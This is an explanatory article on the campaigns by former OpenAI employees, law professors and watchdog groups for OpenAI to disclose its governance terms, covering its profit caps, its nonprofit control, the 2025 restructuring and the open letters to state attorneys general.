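# Calls by former employees and watchdog groups for OpenAI to disclose its governance terms

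## How OpenAI was governed before 2025 and which terms were not public

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. When it set up a business in 2019, it put the charity in control. From April 2025, former employees, law professors and watchdog groups pressed OpenAI, and the state attorneys general who supervise it, over the company's governance terms. These are the legal provisions that fix who controls the company, whose interests come first and who gets the profits. OpenAI had published some of these terms, but others were in private contracts.

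### From charity to capped-profit company

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was incorporated in Delaware on December 8, 2015, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), and has its main office in San Francisco. In its early years it relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) puts at $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

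A corporation's articles of incorporation set its purpose. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes the 2020 version of the OpenAI nonprofit's articles. They give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI calls its mission, and they exclude "the private gain of any person". OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

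The Charter also contains two promises that critics would later cite often. The first is that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity"; a fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. The second is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and names nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI did not repeat this stop-and-assist commitment in the principles it published in April 2026.

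By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that progress depended on computing power, and they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. They did not expect donors to give that much, and a charity has no shares to sell, so they created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

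In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold financial stakes. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. When it announced the arrangement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that all the limited partners signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Their paperwork began with a large purple box containing a notice to that effect. This agreement gave the Charter more legal weight than principles published on a website would normally have.

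OpenAI's structure gained layers over time. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes it as of September 2025. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global.

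### The safeguards Altman described to the Senate

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he described the provisions he said did this (*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*).

Altman told the senators that OpenAI's principal entity was a public charity, which fully controlled the subsidiary that earned the money. Because the board served the nonprofit, he said, each director had to act for its mission, and the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that most directors were independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Under a 2019 rule, only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

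The nonprofit's control was tested six months later, in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The nonprofit had the legal right to overrule everyone, but it depended on employees who could leave and computing power that could be withdrawn. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. At the same trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported both statements in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

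Under Altman's remaining provisions, "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, the nonprofit kept everything above the caps, and AGI itself was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The idea of reserving AGI went back to Microsoft's first investment, when Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's licenses would then end.

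Outsiders had little way to verify this last provision. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer for Musk said that the 2023 version of the partnership had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with what Altman told the Senate in 2023.

### How the profit cap worked

The cap was a multiple of the money an investor put in, set at 100 for the first round. An investor who put in $1 billion on those terms could receive at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get any excess. The nonprofit would get $50 billion if the profits due on that stake came to $150 billion, but the investor would keep all of it if they came to $60 billion. The nonprofit's right to the excess was worth something only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, which its founders said they expected.

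In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said the cap would spread the benefits of AGI and remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

OpenAI's announcement gave only one profit cap, 100 times the amount invested, and it applied to a small part of the money OpenAI raised. The first round was a little over $100 million, so its investors could together take out a little over $10 billion. Microsoft was not among them. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. It said only that it expected lower multiples, and it published no schedule. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, collected what outsiders had pieced together. Altman had said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Two news outlets had reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had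 not acknowledged.

The figures became public in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. Lawyers showed the jury Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its investment. The 20% annual increase was also real. Compounded over four years, it would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion, ignoring inflation adjustments and any payments along the way.

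According to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, the 2023 agreement required OpenAI to generate $275 billion to pay every holder its target amount. The nonprofit was one of those holders, with a target of $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. So the nonprofit stood to receive about 2.2% of the first $275 billion and all of the profit beyond that. Each annual increase in the cap raised that threshold at the nonprofit's expense. The increases also weakened the safety argument for the cap, because a limit that grows by a fifth each year does less to restrain the desire for more profit.

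Nadella defended the terms as compensation for a risk nobody else would take, and said the return could also have been zero. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. The court therefore never decided whether the terms were fair to the charity.

At least one outsider, the columnist Matt Levine, had come close to the total, estimating the old caps at about $272 billion. Before the trial, thezvi cited that estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

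### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A company's shareholders can sue its directors, but a charity has no shareholders, and when its beneficiary is humanity, no one person can easily claim to have been wronged. Delaware and California therefore give the task of enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Not for Private Gain relies here on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that the burden of protecting the beneficiaries falls on the attorney general. California's Government Code gives its attorney general the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. An ordinary citizen who thinks OpenAI has strayed from its mission can do little except write to one of these two officials.

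California has used this power before. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, the state made it give $3.2 billion to health foundations. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, cited the case to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as the key precedent for OpenAI.

As part of an inquiry, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, that the nonprofit's assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and asked what they were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that the office would not say whether OpenAI had replied. An attorney general can therefore obtain such information on the public's behalf without disclosing it.

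OpenAI wanted to adopt the form of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding documents. A PBC's directors must balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of others whom the company affects. A charity's directors do not balance the charity's purpose against such interests, and they may pursue profit only so far as it serves that purpose.

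Enforcement also differs. If a PBC's directors strike the balance badly, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but the people meant to receive the public benefit cannot. Not for Private Gain warned that the only parties able to sue would be those who stood to profit from tipping the balance in their favor.

OpenAI could have chosen a public benefit corporation (PBC) structure in 2019. When asked at the time why it had not, co-founder Greg Brockman said "we needed to custom-write rules" and listed a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

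### The December 2024 proposal

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that its board was considering turning the for-profit subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

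OpenAI again justified this by its need for capital. The 2019 estimate of $10 billion was small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were now investing in AI. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing to back it at that scale but wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". It also wrote that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. It expected the nonprofit to become one of the best-resourced in history.

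The announcement left out most of what Altman had listed for the Senate. OpenAI did not say what would happen to the profit caps, who would govern AGI or whether most of the PBC's directors would be independent. Fortune (2024) expected both the limits on returns and the exception for AGI to change. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, complained of "red flags" and asked how the company would distribute voting rights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The open letter of April 2025 formally asked OpenAI about such omissions. The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 differed from the announced plan in several respects.

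### What outsiders could and could not read

In early 2025, people assessing the proposal could read OpenAI's articles of incorporation, its Charter, its blog posts of 2019 and 2024, Altman's testimony and the nonprofit's tax returns. These documents state the principles clearly but contain few of the numbers and little of the contract language that would show how the principles worked.

The largest gap in the public record was the operating agreement, the contract that set out the rights of the nonprofit, investors and employees in the subsidiary. Some related documents did become public, including a partial copy of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company through which employees held interests in the business. Its first page repeats the public message that the duty to the mission overrides any obligation to make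 a profit, and that the company may never make one. A later page contains a term that no blog post had mentioned, under which a departing member who did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days would lose all their units.

The cap schedule and the nonprofit's exact share remained undisclosed until the trial. Public Citizen noted in September 2024 that the share was "not public". Press reports from 2023 put it at roughly 2%, and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) still used that figure because no better one was available.

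This made it very hard to judge what the nonprofit should receive in exchange for its rights. Public Citizen used the rule of thumb that buyers usually pay a premium of 20 to 30% for control of a company. At 20% of OpenAI's reported $150 billion valuation, the premium was $30 billion. The nonprofit would also have to be compensated for its right to profits above the caps, which the group did not estimate.

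Investors in OpenAI's latest funding rounds had also insisted on conditions, according to its April 2025 court filing. If OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure", the terms would release them from some of their funding commitments or let them take their money back with interest. The passage, which Not for Private Gain quotes, gives no names, amounts or deadlines.

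## The "Not For Private Gain" letters of April and May 2025

On April 17, 2025, a group of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the December 2024 plan. Six days later they published the letter as Not for Private Gain, a title that echoes OpenAI's articles of incorporation.

### Who wrote the April letter and what they asked for

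According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, the main authors were Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer. Hedley is a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, signed with them at the top of the list.

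Thirty-five people and two organizations signed. They included the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, several professors of corporate law, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signature list has ten former OpenAI employees: Hedley and nine people who left between 2020 and 2024. The Associated Press story in Newsday also gives ten, but Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, left out Hedley and counted nine.

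On April 11, five of the ten (Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry) had joined seven other former employees in asking to file a brief on Musk's side in his lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the letter, filed the request for them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one of the twelve, Todor Markov, told the court that OpenAI had used its Charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. The judge refused the request, writing that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court (quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*).

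The letter went to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, with a copy to the nonprofit's board. Its signatories wanted the attorneys general to stop the restructuring in its planned form and get answers from OpenAI. The signatories did not ask OpenAI to publish anything, so the public might have learned nothing even if OpenAI had answered fully.

The group wanted more than a halt to the plan, because the existing safeguards had not kept OpenAI's management from trying to remove them. It also asked the attorneys general to ensure that most of the nonprofit's directors had no personal interest in the business, and that the board had enough staff, money and information to oversee a company valued at $300 billion. It said that any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision should be removed.

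### Six safeguards, several of them unknown

The group took the provisions that Altman had described to the Senate in 2023, added the stop-and-assist commitment, and checked each against the December 2024 plan. Its table reads, in substance:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
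| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns everything above it | Yes | Rumored no |
| Commitment to a board with an independent majority | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity | Yes | No by default |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The two unqualified "no" entries follow from the legal duties of a PBC's directors. The other four depended on terms that OpenAI had not disclosed. On the caps, the group relied on press reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the caps. On the board, it had only conflicting reports about whether Altman would receive shares, including a rumor of a 7% stake, which he denied.

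AGI would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors unless OpenAI arranged otherwise. The group wrote that under the existing structure, the nonprofit could subsidize access to AGI or even hand control of it to a government body. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing whether to drop the clause that kept AGI from Microsoft. Altman had said in 2023 that nonprofit control made a step like stop-and-assist possible. A PBC could repeat the stop-and-assist promise and later abandon it for commercial reasons.

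The "yes" entries are also somewhat uncertain, because the group took them largely from OpenAI's own public statements. If, as Musk's lawyer said at the 2026 trial, Microsoft's access already extended to AGI, the AGI entry made the existing structure look better than it was.

### The thirteen questions

Four of the questions concern the board's reasons. The group asked whether removing nonprofit control was the best way to advance the charitable purpose, what analyses the board had done and what alternatives it had considered. It asked what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards, and September 2024, and whether Altman still believed that a for-profit company has perverse incentives when it builds AGI. It also asked how much investors had pushed for the change, and whether the board had formally approved a funding round that depended on it.

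Two more questions concern the directors' own interests: which directors were taking part in the decision, what conflicts they had, and whether any would receive shares or other benefits in the new company.

The remaining seven questions are about the planned structure. The group asked how the PBC would be governed and who would sit on its board. It asked what would guarantee that the company acted consistently with the mission, and specifically what would ensure that the systems it released were safe and that the benefits of AGI reached everyone rather than going preferentially to investors. It also asked who would have recourse if the PBC did something clearly harmful to humanity, whether the PBC would recommit to the Charter, including stop-and-assist, and whether OpenAI believed that humanity's interests would be in jeopardy if another leading company built AGI first.

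The group asked whether new investors' profits would still be capped, whether profits above the cap would still go to the nonprofit, whether OpenAI would remove past investors' caps, and what the nonprofit would receive in exchange for any change. It also urged the attorneys general to request all of OpenAI's internal analyses of the expected value of profits above the caps. This was probably the most useful request on the list, since the cap schedule was still secret.

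The group asked who would own and control AGI if OpenAI built it, and whether Microsoft would have the same rights to the underlying intellectual property as it had for OpenAI's current systems.

### The argument that no price would be enough

Other opponents of the plan concentrated on price. More than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups had petitioned Bonta on April 9 to make sure the charity received fair value for what it gave up. Hedley's group instead argued that the nonprofit could not lawfully sell control at any price.

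The argument starts from the nonprofit's specific purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is one means to that end, and under the Charter, OpenAI also fulfills its mission if it helps others achieve this. Under the Delaware decision in *Oberly v. Kirby*, an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. The group argued that control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could, because nobody can now buy comparable influence over how AGI develops. If so, giving up control threatens the purpose even when the buyer pays full value.

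The group thought OpenAI's plans for the proceeds made matters worse, because health care, education and science, though worthy causes, are not the nonprofit's purpose. The letter compares the plan to a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a for-profit entity in 1943 to pursue other charitable work. It also cites a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the court found that even a control premium would not compensate the Hershey School Trust for losing control of the Hershey chocolate company.

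*Oberly* supports this argument less than the quotations suggest. In 1985, a family foundation swapped its shares in Alleghany for American Express stock. The foundation's president was also Alleghany's chairman, and Delaware's attorney general challenged the deal as unfair. The Supreme Court of Delaware found the exchange fair and left the directors in place. Just before the passage on the "special duty" of those who run a charity, the court wrote that judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions made by charitable fiduciaries". The letter also relies on a statement that even independent directors cannot validly approve a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose. That statement comes from a footnote about a situation that had not arisen in the case, and the same footnote would put the burden of proof on the attorney general.

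The facts differ from those in *Oberly* in a way that helps the group. The Kirby foundation's purposes were "religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational", and one portfolio of shares could pay for them as well as another. OpenAI's nonprofit has a single purpose, and control of the company bears directly on it. A court could therefore apply the same rule and reach the opposite result, but only if it found that losing control was a real threat to the mission, not if it merely disagreed with the choice.

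It would also have to decide which state's law applied. The group cited a California case for the rule that charities must use contributions only for the purposes for which they received them. In *Oberly*, the Delaware court had preferred the more flexible principles of corporate law to the strict rules that bind trustees.

There is also a practical objection to the claim that no price could be enough for control of OpenAI. Obsolete suggested that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion that lobbied for binding safeguards on all AI developers might serve the mission better than control of one company that others could overtake. OpenAI was not proposing this, so the objection weakens the group's general principle more than its case against the actual plan.

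### OpenAI's case on capital, talent and competition

OpenAI defended the restructuring mainly on competitive grounds. In its April 2025 court filing, it said that every significant competitor could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, and that its own structure made it harder to attract either. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter that its lawyers sent Bonta on May 15, adds that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

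This is a serious argument, since control of a company that cannot pay for computing power is worth little. Hedley's group accepted that the structure put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, but replied that OpenAI had chosen this deliberately. The group thought the argument works only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals do. It doubted this, citing press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests, broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and coerced departing employees into strict non-disparagement agreements.

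All of that had happened under nonprofit control, which might suggest that control was not worth much either. The group answered in a footnote that the existing structure at least provided an enforceable commitment, and that the remedy for breaches was to enforce it. It also responded to the argument that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one, saying that OpenAI could lend its computing power, staff and technology to another American developer.

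The group's strongest reply was that OpenAI had not explained why the nonprofit had to give up control for investors to get the simpler capital structure they wanted. The feature OpenAI had described as unfamiliar to investors was the capped profit interest. OpenAI also had not put a price on control, and the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving it up.

Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, said that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds. But that cap applied only to the first round, and Microsoft's cap was about seven times its investment, so the caps may have put off investors more than Zingales thought.

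### OpenAI keeps nonprofit control and drops the caps

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would be "a large shareholder" in it. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general, but he did not mention the April letter.

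The same announcement settled the rumor about the caps. Altman told employees that OpenAI was replacing its "complex capped-profit structure" with one "where everyone has stock". He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That reasoning is incomplete. If competition holds profits down, the caps will rarely take effect, so keeping them would cost investors little. They matter if one company does come to dominate, and OpenAI was giving up the nonprofit's claim to the profits above the caps in that case.

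Taylor declined to tell reporters how large the nonprofit's stake would be, according to Fortune (2025). SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion of its $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, but its finance chief said of the revision that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, Obsolete reported.

### The follow-up of May 12

Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, the law professor Michael Dorff and Vivian Dong, a colleague of Whitmer's, wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12. They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but said that OpenAI had released too little detail for anyone to judge it. Not for Private Gain therefore assessed how the plan would work under Delaware law if OpenAI added no special terms. In the updated table, the entry on caps changed from "rumored no" to "no", and the entries on the mission's priority and the duty to it changed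 from "no" to "no by default". The other three entries did not change.

The letters' main objection was that controlling who sits on a board does not change its members' legal duties. If the nonprofit dismissed the PBC's directors for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance profit and mission, and might feel bound to make the same choice.

The nonprofit would also lose its role in running the business. Tong (2025), in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*, noted that as manager of the existing company it had day-to-day authority, including the power to fire executives. A controlling shareholder normally elects directors, may be able to remove them, and votes on fundamental transactions. Because the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit and not the PBC, they would also lose any power the nonprofit lost. Shareholders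 could in theory enforce a PBC's public benefit, but the group knew of no reported case of their doing so in the decade or more since Delaware created the form.

The group proposed that OpenAI write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. It also proposed making this duty enforceable, either by giving the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement or by creating an equally strong and independent form of oversight. Because the operating agreement was not public, the attorneys general could have checked whether OpenAI had met that standard, but outsiders could not. According to the group's November 2025 statement, the October 2025 restructuring included a narrower version of the proposed duty, covering safety and security decisions.

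The follow-up letter set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI. The group wrote that it did not mean to play down these issues, but that a legally enforceable duty to the mission mattered most.

### What OpenAI told California's attorney general

OpenAI's lawyers wrote the May 15 letter in response to the California nonprofits' petition of April 9, not to the letters from Hedley's group. It became public because Obsolete obtained it. The letter includes terms that the May 5 announcement had left out. The nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a change to the mission or a sale of the company. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the power to fire directors was still undecided. Hedley's group had asked for that power in its follow-up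 letter.

OpenAI's lawyers also confirmed that the PBC's directors would have the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests. They wrote that the nonprofit would have "access to" the PBC's intellectual property and technology, which Obsolete took to mean a license rather than ownership. They also said that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure. Obsolete thought this contradicted earlier reports that the October 2024 round had more demand than shares, though both could be true if other investors were eager enough.

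The lawyers promised that the nonprofit's board would keep its independent majority but made no such promise about the PBC's board. They described the nonprofit's future stake only as "substantial" and did not say who would own AGI or whether the stop-and-assist commitment would bind the PBC.

Whitmer welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had over the existing company. In the Tech Policy Press article *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, the group wrote that the mission would still play a much weaker role than before.

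The lawyers said they valued the work of the civic leaders behind the petition, but they repeatedly linked criticism of OpenAI to its competitors. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom stood to profit if it failed, had "sponsored a false narrative", and they named Musk nearly twenty times. They also faulted the petitioners for saying OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, although that was OpenAI's announced plan when the petitioners wrote.

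OpenAI had made a similar suggestion in April, when it told reporters that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Markov, who had joined the court brief, did work there, but none of the former employees who signed the letter did. Hedley's group told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk.

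## "The OpenAI Files" and the open letter to OpenAI, June to August 2025

In May 2025, Tyler Johnston was turning a year's collection of public material about OpenAI into a report. Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit watchdog, published the report on June 18 as *The OpenAI Files* (2025). In August, Johnston helped organize an open letter that asked OpenAI for its governance terms.

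### What Johnston collected

The Files are an interactive website of more than 50 pages. Johnston drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports, according to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. A press release from The Tech Oversight Project, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), puts the number of sources at over 200, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) pointed out that news outlets had already reported much of this. But Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reported that the sources also included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company.

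Johnston described the work to Field as "an archival project" and said readers should draw their own conclusions. In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, had already accused Altman of lying repeatedly to board members and of "self-dealing".

The two groups sorted their findings into four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. *Major Areas of Concern*, a forum copy of the findings, charges that OpenAI cut the time and resources for safety testing to meet product deadlines. It also charges that Altman signed documents authorizing a scheme that threatened departing employees' equity, then claimed not to know about it. The 2023 agreement for Aestas, the employees' holding company, does contain a term that threatens departing employees' equity.

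That charge is stronger than most of the others because it rests on comparing a public statement with a contract. Much of the evidence about Altman's character consists of colleagues' opinions reported by journalists, and there were fewer independent witnesses than the number of sources suggests. The site quotes Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, both doubting that Altman should lead the company to AGI. These quotations come from a single article in The Atlantic.

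### Findings on the restructuring and the board

The groups wrote that OpenAI planned to remove the limits on investors' returns as part of the restructuring, that the nonprofit might keep control in name but lose the authority it needed, and that investors had pressed for these changes. The second point was also the main objection in the May 12 follow-up letter to the attorneys general.

The third point goes a little beyond the evidence. The groups wrote that OpenAI had admitted to changing its structure for investors who wanted, among other things, unlimited returns. OpenAI had told a court only that some of its funding depended on a simpler capital structure. The groups' inference is fair, given how unusual the caps were, but only the funding agreements could confirm it.

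The groups also examined directors' conflicts of interest. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, so a director could own a large stake in one of its suppliers or customers and still vote as an independent. The groups thought several directors had outside investments that stood to gain from OpenAI's partnerships. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* later cited the groups' findings on three of these directors: Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo.

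Altman had said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The groups replied that much of his $1.6 billion fortune was in companies that did business with OpenAI, such as Retro Biosciences. Their list of his holdings, which Field called a "best guess", also included Reddit, Stripe and the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy. Some of these companies were only in talks with OpenAI.

A shared business interest does not prove that a director voted for private reasons. Judging that would require knowing the size of each stake, how much OpenAI's plans affected its value, and whether the director took part in the decision. The groups noted that OpenAI had not announced any recusals from the restructuring vote. Directors may have recused themselves without an announcement, but the public could not tell.

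### The profit cap and its annual increase

According to the groups' summary, OpenAI had once capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment so that the proceeds would go to humanity if AI came to automate all human labor. That cap applied to first-round investors, while Microsoft's was about seven times its investment.

Over time, though, the caps were much looser than either number suggests, because they reportedly increased by 20% a year. Evidence at the Musk trial later confirmed the increase. The summary did not mention it, but the organizers of the August letter did, according to *OpenAI Sparks Trust Crisis*, a forum post about that letter.

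If the increase applied to the first-round cap, the limit after *n* years would be 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the investment. It would double in less than four years and pass 100,000 times the investment in about 38 years, around 2063. First-round investors put in a little over $100 million, so by then they could receive more than $10 trillion if they had taken nothing out before. Microsoft's cap, starting from seven times, would reach 100 times in about 15 years.

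Few investments grow by 20% a year for decades, so a cap that rises at that rate will rarely limit anyone's returns in the long run. The cap would still have mattered if OpenAI had built AGI within a few years and its profits had jumped. The groups were worried about that case, and their objection to removing the caps holds for it. The objection is weaker for a slow transition, in which the old terms might have sent the nonprofit very little.

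### What the groups wanted OpenAI to change

The groups organized their proposed reforms under responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. They wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, keep putting its mission first, and set up oversight strong enough to hold it to its past commitments. They also wanted its leaders carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest.

These are requests for OpenAI to act differently. The summary doesn't list documents for OpenAI to publish, although the complaint about recusals implies that it should at least have said who was voting. But outsiders could not have verified most of the reforms without new documents. If OpenAI had agreed to keep the caps, for example, the public still would not have known what most of them were.

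The groups' collection shows that OpenAI's public position changed. In 2019, the company promised to put its mission ahead of investors' returns, but its December 2024 plan was for a PBC that would balance the two. The collection could not reveal the terms of unpublished contracts. The groups' diagram of OpenAI's corporate structure was another best guess, and OpenAI did not correct it. The company declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan.

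### EyesOnOpenAI and the April petition

The California groups behind the April 9 petition to Rob Bonta joined Johnston in August. By then their coalition had grown to more than 60 organizations and taken the name EyesOnOpenAI. It was associated with the San Francisco Foundation, and Orson Aguilar of the nonprofit LatinoProsperity was a co-chair.

The coalition was mainly concerned with what would happen to the charity's wealth. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called OpenAI "effectively one of the largest nonprofit entities in history" in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). She told Field that the public owned its assets. The foundation wanted those assets governed independently, and asked how much equity the nonprofit would receive and how the new company would be run.

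OpenAI replied in its May 15 letter to Bonta that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and the law. Representatives of the foundation also met with OpenAI in 2025 to ask about the restructuring, but according to Bell, OpenAI did not answer their questions.

After OpenAI revised its plan in May, the coalition argued that the public still could not tell whether the company was pursuing its mission or profit, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Challenges OpenAI's Nonprofit Governance*. The coalition wanted to know who ultimately controlled the charitable assets and how OpenAI was using them.

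### The open letter of August 4

"Not For Private Gain", the Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI published their joint letter on August 4. Nathan Calvin, a lead author on the "Not For Private Gain" letters, was general counsel of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for responsible AI development.

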